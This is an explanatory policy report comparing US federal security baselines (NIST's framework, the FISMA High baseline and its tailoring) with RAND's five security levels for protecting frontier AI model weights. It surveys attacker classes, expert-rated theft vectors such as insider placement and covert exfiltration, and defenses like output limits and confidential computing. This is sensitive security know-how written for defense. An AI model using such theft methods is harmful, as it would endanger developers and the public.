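# US federal security baselines compared with RAND's security levels for AI model weights

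## Model weights, security controls and government authorization

To protect a computer system, US federal agencies start with a baseline, a published set of safeguards chosen according to how much harm a breach would do. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, proposed five security levels for the weights of advanced AI models, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop rather than by the harm a breach would do (RAND, 2024).

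A public body might run a copy of a leading AI model on a system that the government has approved, perhaps even for Top Secret information. Does that approval mean the model is safe from a leading foreign state that has made stealing it a top priority? The answer depends on what there is to steal and on what exactly an official approves when approving a system.

### What there is to steal

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts well. The relevant models here are frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

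Most of a developer's spending goes into producing the weights. Training requires enormous computing power, a great deal of data and techniques that were hard to develop. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of them old models now. Someone who steals the weights skips the training and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from how the file is organized.

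*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts model weights with other secrets an AI company keeps, such as training techniques. A stolen technique is useful only to a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but someone who steals weights can immediately run the model, or train it further for their own purposes, without doing any research.

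Nor can the developer get it back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and none of those powers reach a copy on somebody else's machine. The owner of a stolen password can change it; there is no equivalent for weights, because the numbers go on working wherever they are. This has already happened on a small scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. (The same logic covers deliberate release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no point in guarding any particular copy, so the whole subject concerns models that their developers keep closed.)

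The weights of a frontier model are also unusual things to keep secret, because they take up terabytes and are in constant use on many machines that answer requests from the internet. A secret on paper is small and can stay in a safe until someone with permission needs to read it.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, and copying the weights over a network takes time. Moving one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but about three months if outgoing traffic is limited to one megabit a second. The weights are also in constant use, which exposes them to attack, since a model that serves customers online is hard to cut off from the outside world. Developers can reduce this exposure because hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the file rather than get answers from it. A developer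 can therefore keep the weights in a few places and let people reach them only through interfaces that resist copying, which is why RAND thinks weights are easier to protect than architecture or training data.

### From category to controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the procedure federal agencies use to approve their systems. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) has a preparatory step and six main steps: categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor it. The White House Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to follow the framework.

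A control is a single security requirement in SP 800-53, a catalogue that NIST also maintains. AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", is a useful example to follow through the procedure because it concerns where data may travel, and stealing weights means moving data somewhere it should not go.

An agency setting up a system to hold a frontier model's weights first rates the harm that would result if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity), or if users could not reach it (availability). Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system. If theft of the weights could do catastrophic harm, the system is high-impact, even if an outage would do little harm.

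That level determines which security baseline applies. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three, one per level. They are still current, because NIST's August 2025 revision of the control catalogue made no changes to the baselines, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. AC-4 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The high baseline also includes one enhancement to AC-4, a stricter add-on that deals with encrypted traffic. The catalogue has 29 other current enhancements to AC-4, including mechanisms that let data pass in only one direction. None of these is in any baseline, so an agency that wants them has to add them itself.

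The wording of the control matters as much as its presence. AC-4, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement*, requires an organization to enforce approved rules on the flow of information within the system and between connected systems. The control leaves a blank for the organization's own flow policies. One agency might write that no large file may ever leave the machines that hold the weights. Another might write that outgoing traffic must pass through a firewall that blocks a list of forbidden addresses. Both would have filled in the blank, but the two systems would protect the weights from theft very differently.

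Blanks like this appear throughout the catalogue. NIST's neighbouring control on user accounts, for example, requires an agency to disable expired accounts within a period that the agency defines. The catalogue leaves these values open because it has to serve both a payroll office and a weapons laboratory, and no single number would suit both. As a result, two systems with identical lists of controls can differ a good deal in strength.

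NIST treats the baseline as a starting point that an agency may tailor by removing, adding or adjusting controls. The agency may leave out a control that does not apply, or replace one that is too expensive or technically impossible with another that gives comparable protection. It may consider cost and schedule, but it may not drop controls arbitrarily. It has to account for every control in the baseline and write down its reasons.

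An overlay is a published tailoring of a baseline, done once for many organizations that face the same special circumstances. It can be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies, and it can address a technology, a kind of mission or a kind of threat. NIST's examples of threats are insiders and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems), and lists model weights among the components the series covers.

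After the agency has built its controls, an assessor checks whether each one is in place, works as intended and produces the result that the requirements call for. For AC-4, the assessor checks that the filters and firewalls enforce the agency's flow policy, so a system with modest protections passes if the policy requires no more. Assessors have traditionally marked each control separately as satisfied or not satisfied. NIST has some reservations about this practice, noting that protection seldom comes from one control alone and that a single failure may not affect the system's overall protection.

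### What the official decides

The package then goes to the authorizing official, one senior manager in the agency. It contains the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Suppose the assessor has found that an old backup server on the weights system can still send files to the outside, contrary to the agency's policy under AC-4. The official can require a repair before the system starts up, approve the system now and put the repair on the list, or accept the risk. If the official accepts the risk, the weakness stays on record and the agency watches for anything that makes it worse.

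NIST allows only the authorizing official to accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate that decision. NIST also says that some risk remains whatever the official does. How much is tolerable depends on the organization, and the official has to balance security against the mission the system serves. An official may authorize a system that the agency badly needs despite flaws that would lead them to reject a less useful one.

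The result, if favourable, is an authorization to operate (ATO). An ATO comes with conditions and usually an expiry date, though the agency can omit the date if its monitoring keeps the official continuously informed. NIST's glossary still includes the older term, accreditation, which it defines, in an entry taken from a federal standard, as a management decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" of doing so.

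So an ATO is a decision to accept risk, not a finding that the system would withstand a specific attacker. The package may well include test results, and a conscientious official will have read it closely, but an official who grants an ATO is not claiming that, for instance, a foreign intelligence service would fail to get in. Two officials could read the same package and decide differently without either being wrong, since their organizations may tolerate different amounts of risk.

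The procedure does consider attackers. NIST treats threat as one of four factors in risk, alongside vulnerability, likelihood and impact, and an agency that knows a foreign intelligence service is after its data can and should add controls to match. But the framework leaves that judgment to the agency, so an outsider who knows only that a system has an ATO can't tell how carefully the agency considered foreign intelligence services or what it concluded.

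Organizations can also reuse each other's authorization packages. The software company Rise8 quotes NIST's provision for an "authorization to use", under which one organization accepts the information in a package that another has already produced for a system with federal authorization. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but the second organization relies on an assessment done for the first one's purposes, and its own official still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

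In the last step, monitoring, the agency continually reassesses its controls, records changes to the system and its surroundings, and reports to the official. If the agency added a connection between the weights system and an outside contractor, it would have to revisit its flow policy under AC-4 and perhaps go back to the official.

### Who sets the rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) directs NIST to write minimum security requirements for ordinary civilian systems, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. FISMA does not cover a private company that keeps its own model on its own servers for its own business, though NIST invites such companies to use the baselines voluntarily. A separate government programme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), applies the same catalogue of controls to providers of commercial cloud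 services that agencies buy.

NIST's standards don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree to them. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body with defense, intelligence and civilian members, issues the governing policy for these systems and an instruction on how to categorize them and choose controls. The Defense Department has its own instruction for applying the framework, and the intelligence agencies follow directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Civilian, defense and intelligence officials wrote the NIST documents together, and classified programs use the same control identifiers as civilian agencies, such as AC-4, under different rules.

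Which of the two regimes applies depends on what a system does and whether its contents are classified. A national security system handles classified information or serves intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, weapons, or another function critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems for payroll and other routine administration do not count, even at the Pentagon. The definition does not depend on how valuable a system's contents are or how much harm their theft could do, so a government system that holds a frontier model's weights is a national security system only if the weights are classified or the system serves one of those functions.

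## RAND's five security levels and the attackers they are measured against

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, bases its security levels on the attackers a system should keep out, whereas an agency can complete NIST's procedure without naming any. The report divides attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed to stop the class with the same number.

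### Five classes of attack

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers | Individual professionals; low-priority work by capable groups |
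| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | Ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
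| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The figures are rough ceilings, and each class can do everything that the classes below it can do.

Operational capacity (OC) levels classify individual operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. For scale, it cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The same intelligence service might therefore send the equivalent of a hundred people after one target and a thousand after another, depending on how much its government wants what is there. To judge whether a system could hold off a particular state, its owner has to estimate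 how high a priority the system is for that state.

The attackers' budgets cover only the operation itself. A state that already has a stock of software flaws and trained agents doesn't pay for them again each time it uses them. RAND therefore warns against measuring a system's safety by what an attack would cost someone starting from scratch, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser.

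OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a gang but may already have access to the weights. RAND put them in one class because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment, and the measures for SL3 cover both.

RAND defines each of the first four security levels by the attacks a system "can likely thwart". These are "amateur attempts" at SL1, "most professional opportunistic efforts" at SL2, "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" at SL3, and "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" at SL4. RAND claims less for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5). The definition requires only a plausible case for this claim, and some OC5 operations would succeed even if the claim were true.

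### How the experts scored the attacks

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to its report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and six were national security officials who specialize in that field. The others were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

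From the interviews and the literature, the researchers drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
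- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. It also included a few attacks because several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. These are mostly methods used by states, so outsiders can't check some of the entries that matter most for OC5.

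The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed at each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. They assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any particular defense that the attack consists of defeating. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if more steps remain.

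In candidate placement, for example, the attacker trains someone, helps them become a strong applicant and gets them hired into a sensitive job. RAND's table scores this 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, meaning that a criminal gang has at most a one-in-five chance of success, an ordinary state operation has roughly an even chance, and a top-priority state operation succeeds more than four times in five. States do much better because many employers look for the same qualifications, so an intelligence service can train people long before it knows where it will send them. One historical case is Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed information about Israeli chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

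These odds apply to a single attempt. If an OC4 operation has a 50 percent chance of placing someone, and a state makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. A low score is therefore less reassuring if several states want the target or one state will keep trying.

The scores also helped RAND assign defenses to security levels. A defense against an attack goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. Defenses against candidate placement, which means planting spies in the company, therefore start at SL4, so a company that worries only about criminals does not need them. RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, and further rounds of expert comment shaped the final lists.

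Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. They include candidate placement, bypassing physical access controls, using investments or legal pressure as leverage over an organization, and picking up signals that equipment emits unintentionally (TEMPEST attacks are the best-known kind). An organization moving from SL3 to SL4 has to start defending against all nine except a military takeover of the site.

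A military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, so it belongs to SL5. It is the only attack that first scores above 1 at OC5. The main change from OC4 to OC5 is that attacks become more reliable, with the number receiving the top score rising from 9 to 20 of the 38. The gap is especially large for digital attacks on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Such attacks score 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. On these estimates, disconnecting the weights would usually stop such an attack by an ordinary state operation, but a top-priority operation would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting in.

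### What each level adds

For each level, RAND wrote a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum needed. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 amount to thorough ordinary corporate security: prompt software updates, encryption, physical security keys for logging in, weights kept on servers and never on laptops, and a penetration test by an outside firm. Neither level addresses insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

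At **SL3**, the organization stores the weights in a small number of central locations, and staff can no longer read the file directly. They work with it through an interface that makes copying hard. RAND offers three designs. The security team can limit researchers to a set of approved functions that would be difficult to abuse, such as one that takes text as input and returns text. Researchers can instead run any code they like on a machine that limits total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

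An output limit is hard to set because a thief doesn't need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight still performs decently, and in some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. This is hard to reconcile with one of RAND's own examples, in which researchers might each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. An attacker would need to control all of them, but the example shows that the benchmark numbers are rough and need checking before anyone builds to them.

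SL3 also adds an insider threat programme, with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Anyone going from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints.

At **SL4**, the organization no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, which may be a single server or an entire data center. The setup has a few tightly managed connections to the outside, which run through specialized chips that cannot execute arbitrary code. The organization also enforces the output limit physically, for instance with low-bandwidth cables, and now applies it to every connection, including the one that serves customers.

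RAND suggests limiting output to around 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file at that rate. But 1.6 kilobytes is only about 250 words of plain text, so a popular chatbot would need many separate setups, and each would give a thief another channel for copying the weights. The experts argued heatedly about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to normal use.

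The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running. Encryption normally protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder can copy them then. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a sealed area of the hardware, using a key that never leaves it. Only code that the organization has audited and signed can run there, and that code can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. In mid-2024, the versions available on AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip, so the SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing only "when available".

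Guards and electronic systems monitor every route into an SL4 setup, and no individual or pair can enter without further approval. Phones and laptops are not allowed near it. Staff with direct access to the weights go through a reliability programme like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level hackers. The team also places software inside the setup that keeps trying to send itself to the internet, so that the team can find holes in the isolation before an attacker does.

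**SL5.** One option is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, where several people must review anything that leaves and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. (This allowance is larger than the SL4 limit would be for a one-terabyte model, but it covers reviewed transfers rather than an open connection.) An isolated network suits training and some research, but it can't run a model that answers the public's questions. For that, RAND proposes a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but would have no means of outputting the weights. The researchers knew of no existing version in 2024.

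Armed guards protect an SL5 site at all times, and nobody interacts with the system alone. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and planted bugs. If someone loses a decryption key, the data is permanently lost, because there is no recovery procedure that attackers could exploit. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, since an attacker could threaten them.

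RAND also cites government standards at the top three levels, including FedRAMP High at SL4 and the protections for Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) at SL5.

### Two, four and eight layers

SL3 has two independent security layers, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight. RAND calls a layer independent if the organization believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test.

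The OC numbers reflect how many zero-days an attacker is likely to have. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. OC3 attackers occasionally have one, OC4 attackers have many, and OC5 attackers can keep producing them.

Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of breaking each layer of security. The chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. If a very strong attacker has an 80 percent chance of breaking each layer, the figures are 64, 41 and 17 percent, so even eight layers leave a real chance of theft.

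This also assumes that the layers are independent, which is difficult to achieve. Several layers may run on the same make of chip or depend on the same administrator, and an attacker who compromises that chip or administrator defeats them all at once. An assessor who only counts layers could easily overestimate how secure a system is.

### How much the scale can support

RAND defines each security level by which operations a system would stop. The benchmarks are estimates of what that would take, and RAND states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An organization could follow the SL4 list and still lose its weights to an OC4 operation, for example through a forgotten backup copy. Another might reach SL4 by different means. The benchmarks are most useful for spotting shortfalls, because a system that lacks much of the SL4 list, with nothing equivalent in its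 place, probably isn't at SL4.

The estimates are also least certain at the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only on details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's published scores fall roughly in the middle of these opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

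The researchers think the scores are more likely to be too low than too high. State-backed intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts said the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. This is a good reason for caution, but it also means much of the evidence about OC5 is testimony from people who can't show what they have seen.

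SL5 mistakenly requires the tamper-resistant device to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for equipment that handles encryption. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) describes the standard as having only four levels. RAND may have meant the highest of them, but it also says that meeting the standard might not be enough and recommends getting advice from national security agencies. Anyone building or buying such a device will therefore have to settle the requirement with those agencies.

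In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Several of the measures still needed development, and the researchers expected organizations to need help from the national security community. They left out anything that required novel research or might be impossible, so they saw the obstacle mainly as engineering work that nobody had done. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for part of SL5, covering purpose-built facilities for running trained models. These facilities would use hardware that lets data pass in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly, and they would accept limited connectivity and fixed software. The design makes SL5 look more attainable than it did in 2024, but it does not show that a working facility would withstand an OC5 operation.

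### What has changed since 2024

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including getting an employee to reveal something in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and SL1 to SL5. To protect its insights, an organization starts with a suitable level of protection for its weights and adds to it, mainly by dividing knowledge among separate groups so that no one person has all of it. At the top level, the added measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

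In the earlier disagreements, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against attacks by states. The intelligence experts have probably seen more such attacks, but they also come from organizations where shielded rooms are normal, so their view doesn't settle whether the measures are needed.

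AI could change the scale more fundamentally, because RAND defines its operational capacity classes by skilled people, time and money, and AI that does skilled security work lets an attacker get more from each. A gang of ten with enough AI agents might find software flaws at a rate that only a state agency could have managed in 2024. The scores most likely to change are those for direct access to zero-days at scale, which RAND rated 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five classes. RAND did not include this attack among the seven it marked as liable to change very quickly, which were social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI.

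AI does not give a gang the other advantages of states, such as legal cover, control of telephone networks or decades of access to foreign institutions, because these do not come from skilled labour that software can replace. A gang with good AI might therefore hack like an OC4 operation while remaining at OC3 in everything else. At SL3, two independent layers of defense are supposed to be enough because attackers have zero-days only occasionally. If criminals had plenty of zero-days, an organization that feared only criminals would need the four layers of SL4, though perhaps not SL4's defenses against planted employees.

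Some evidence suggests that weak attackers can now do more than the 2024 scores indicate, but AI is not clearly the reason. In 2024, the experts gave amateurs a score of 1 for tampering with the outside code that an organization builds into its own software. In the later study, the experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for every class, including OC1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to exploit open-source software. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later study concerned insights and converted yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale. Its main workshop also took place in May 2025, so its ratings are limited evidence about attackers equipped with the AI of late 2026.

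For a system that has to withstand OC5 attackers, AI's effect on the strongest attackers matters more than its effect on weaker ones. States can add AI tools to their existing capabilities. Defenders can use the same tools, and the SL5 benchmark already includes a dedicated team that searches the organization's own systems for zero-days. A small, isolated system with little code gives that team a realistic chance of finding flaws before attackers do, and a better chance than it would have with most internet-connected services.

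## The FISMA High baseline

FISMA High is the strictest of NIST's three baselines for unclassified federal systems. A civilian agency that took custody of a frontier model's weights would probably start from it, but only if the agency rated the harm from a breach as high.

### Rating a server that holds weights

The ratings come from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199 for short. In it NIST considers harm to the organization's operations, its assets or individuals, and gives four examples of the severe or catastrophic effect that earns a high rating:

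- the organization can no longer perform one or more of its primary functions
- its assets suffer major damage
- it suffers a major financial loss
- people die or suffer life-threatening injuries

At moderate, the organization can still do its main work, though much less effectively, and nobody's life is in danger.

Suppose a government testing institute keeps an unreleased frontier model on an unclassified server. If a thief copied the weights, the institute could keep testing with its own copy, and the developer would bear most of the financial loss. An official who considered only the institute's own operations and assets might therefore rate the impact of a loss of confidentiality as moderate.

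That reading is hard to defend. Developers would probably stop lending models to an institute that had lost one, and the institute could then no longer do its main job. FIPS 199 also tells agencies to apply the definitions in the context of the overall national interest, and NIST's 2020 baselines document counts harm to other organizations and to the Nation. If the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, its theft could also lead to deaths.

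The argument about lives depends on the model. An official who thought a thief could download equally capable weights could choose a lower rating in good faith. For an unreleased frontier model, though, high is the natural rating.

Integrity is less clear. Someone who secretly altered the weights could cause the institute to test a different model from the one the developer meant to release. Moderate seems reasonable, or high if the government relies on the results to decide whether a dangerous model may go on sale. Availability is probably low, because the institute could wait out a failure or ask the developer for another copy. In NIST's notation, the result is:

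SC weights server = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

In a similar example from NIST, a law enforcement body rates its extremely sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability.

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three values, so the weights server is a high-impact system. NIST uses this rule because the three kinds of harm are connected. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to read the weights can usually delete them too.

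The rule puts very different systems in the same category. Another of NIST's examples is a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. It rates high because false or missing sensor data could be disastrous, although outsiders reading that data would do no harm. A power system that has to keep running therefore starts from the same baseline as a server whose weights have to stay secret.

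The rating is also the same whether the agency expects attacks from an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service, because NIST leaves the analysis of threats to a later risk assessment.

### What the baseline contains

The High baseline contains 370 controls and enhancements in 18 families, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing of the catalogue. Of these, 287 also apply to moderate-impact systems and 83 appear only at High.

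| Family | In the High baseline | Only at High |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 46 | 7 |
| Contingency planning | 35 | 12 |
| Configuration management | 32 | 8 |
| System and communications protection | 30 | 5 |
| System and information integrity | 28 | 10 |
| Identification and authentication | 26 | 2 |
| Audit and accountability | 25 | 9 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 25 | 7 |
| System and services acquisition | 21 | 4 |
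| Incident response | 18 | 5 |
| Assessment, authorization and monitoring | 14 | 4 |
| Supply chain risk management | 14 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12 | 3 |
| Risk assessment | 11 | 1 |
| Media protection | 10 | 3 |
| Personnel security | 10 | 1 |
| Planning | 7 | 0 |
| Awareness and training | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **370** | **83** |

Several of the 83 would help protect weights. CA-8 requires penetration testing, and an enhancement to it requires an independent tester. SC-7(21) isolates parts of the system from one another, so an intruder in one part can't move freely into the next. AU-9(2) keeps logs on a physically separate machine, which makes it harder for someone who takes over the server to erase the evidence. SA-21 requires the agency to screen the system's developers.

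Contingency planning, which covers backups and disaster recovery, is the second-largest family and has the most additions at High. It suits the power system much better than the weights server. CP-6 requires an alternate storage site, and CP-9(5) requires transferring backups to it. An institute that followed both literally would keep a second copy of the weights in another building, where someone else could steal it. The baseline requires encryption for backups, but RAND advises keeping weights in as few places as possible.

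### Controls that no baseline selects

The catalogue also contains controls that would make theft of the weights harder but that NIST has left out of all three baselines:

- **AC-3(2), dual authorization:** two people must approve a sensitive action, so a single dishonest employee can't carry it out.
- **AC-4(9), human reviews:** a person checks certain information before it crosses a boundary.
- **SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration:** the agency takes measures to stop data leaving without permission, and tests them.
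- **SI-4(18), covert exfiltration:** the agency analyses outgoing traffic for signs that someone is hiding stolen data in it.
- **SC-31, covert channel analysis:** the agency looks for ways to pass information through features that nobody designed for communication, such as the timing of a program's responses.
- **PE-19, information leakage:** the agency protects equipment against spying on the electromagnetic signals it emits.
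- **CA-8(2), red team exercises:** testers imitate a real adversary's attempt to break in.

The High baseline has some defenses against exfiltration. SC-7(5) blocks network traffic by default and allows only approved exceptions, and SI-4(4) monitors traffic in both directions. These help against a careless thief, but one who sends the weights out slowly through an approved connection may get past both. SC-7(10) and SI-4(18) are aimed at that case.

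These omissions make sense for ordinary systems, since two-person approval or electromagnetic shielding would be expensive and inconvenient in most offices. FedRAMP adds some controls for cloud services.

NIST has expanded the catalogue since 2020 but has not updated the baselines to match. The control and enhancements it added in 2023 are in no baseline, according to its *SP800.53.r5.1.1 FAQ*, and agencies may defer that release's changes until Revision 6, for which NIST had set no date at the time. The three items added in August 2025 are not in any baseline either, so a newly built High system can meet its baseline without any of these additions.

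### What NIST assumed about threats

In setting the baselines, NIST assumes that systems are general-purpose and networked, that they have many users, and that not all users may see all of the information. It also assumes that the information stays useful for at least days or weeks and that the organization has the staff and money to run the controls.

A second list gives conditions that NIST says are "not addressed in the baselines":

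- Insider threats exist within the organization.
- The system handles classified information.
- Advanced persistent threats exist within the organization.
- Laws, directives, regulations or policies require specialized protection for the information.
- The system communicates with others across different security domains, for example between a secret network and an open one.

If any of these conditions holds, NIST says the agency will probably need more controls for adequate protection. The list applies to all three baselines, including High, and appears in the current document, which accompanies Revision 5 of the catalogue.

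At least two of the conditions apply to the weights server. The institute has employees who could copy or leak the model, and skilled state hackers are the intruders most likely to want it. A third would apply if law or policy required special protection. Under NIST's guidance, the unmodified High baseline is therefore probably not enough for frontier weights.

Many of the baseline's controls do hinder insiders and state hackers. Agencies must screen staff, divide sensitive duties between people, and give each person no more access than their work requires. At the High level, they must also monitor accounts for unusual activity. NIST says it considered threats as far as it could, given how quickly they change.

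A High system would be much harder for a dishonest employee to steal from than one with no controls. But NIST did not choose the baseline's 370 items to stop a determined insider or a persistent state intruder, so an agency can't cite the baseline as evidence that it would stop either. To show that its system would stop them, the agency needs a separate argument and probably extra controls.

The wording about advanced persistent threats is slightly ambiguous. A threat "within" an organization could mean an intruder already inside the network, or one that the organization faces. On the first reading, the baselines might still aim to keep such intruders out, but they would not address what happens after an intruder gets in, when many of the measures that protect weights matter most.

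### How two High systems can differ

FIPS 200 allows no waivers. A federal agency must use every control in the baseline unless NIST's tailoring guidance permits an exception. The guidance permits many exceptions, so the practical strength of a High system depends heavily on how the agency tailors the baseline.

NIST identifies 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability and ten that support only confidentiality. Thirty-five of the 39 are in the High baseline, and none is in the Low baseline. Because the weights server rates low for availability, the institute could drop all 35, as long as a risk assessment supports the change and the change does not weaken protection for security-relevant information. The server would still be a high-impact system, with 335 controls left.

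Dropping the 35 controls might even make the weights safer. They include requirements for an alternate storage site and for transferring backups to it, so the institute would no longer have to guard a second copy elsewhere.

Other exceptions could do more harm. An agency may leave out a control that would interfere with its mission. AC-10, which appears only at High, limits how many sessions an account can have open at once. An institute that runs hundreds of automated tests in parallel could reasonably argue that the limit would stop its work, but removing the limit would also make the account more useful to a thief. A responsible official would have to approve the institute's reasons.

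A system can also inherit common controls, which another part of the organization runs for many systems. The weights server might rely on the department's guards, background checks and network monitoring. This saves money and often works better than what a small team could build alone. But the department may have planned its guards and checks for ordinary offices. NIST expects the system's owner and authorizing official to decide whether inherited controls match the risk. This step is easy to neglect when the same controls have been sufficient for every other system in the building.

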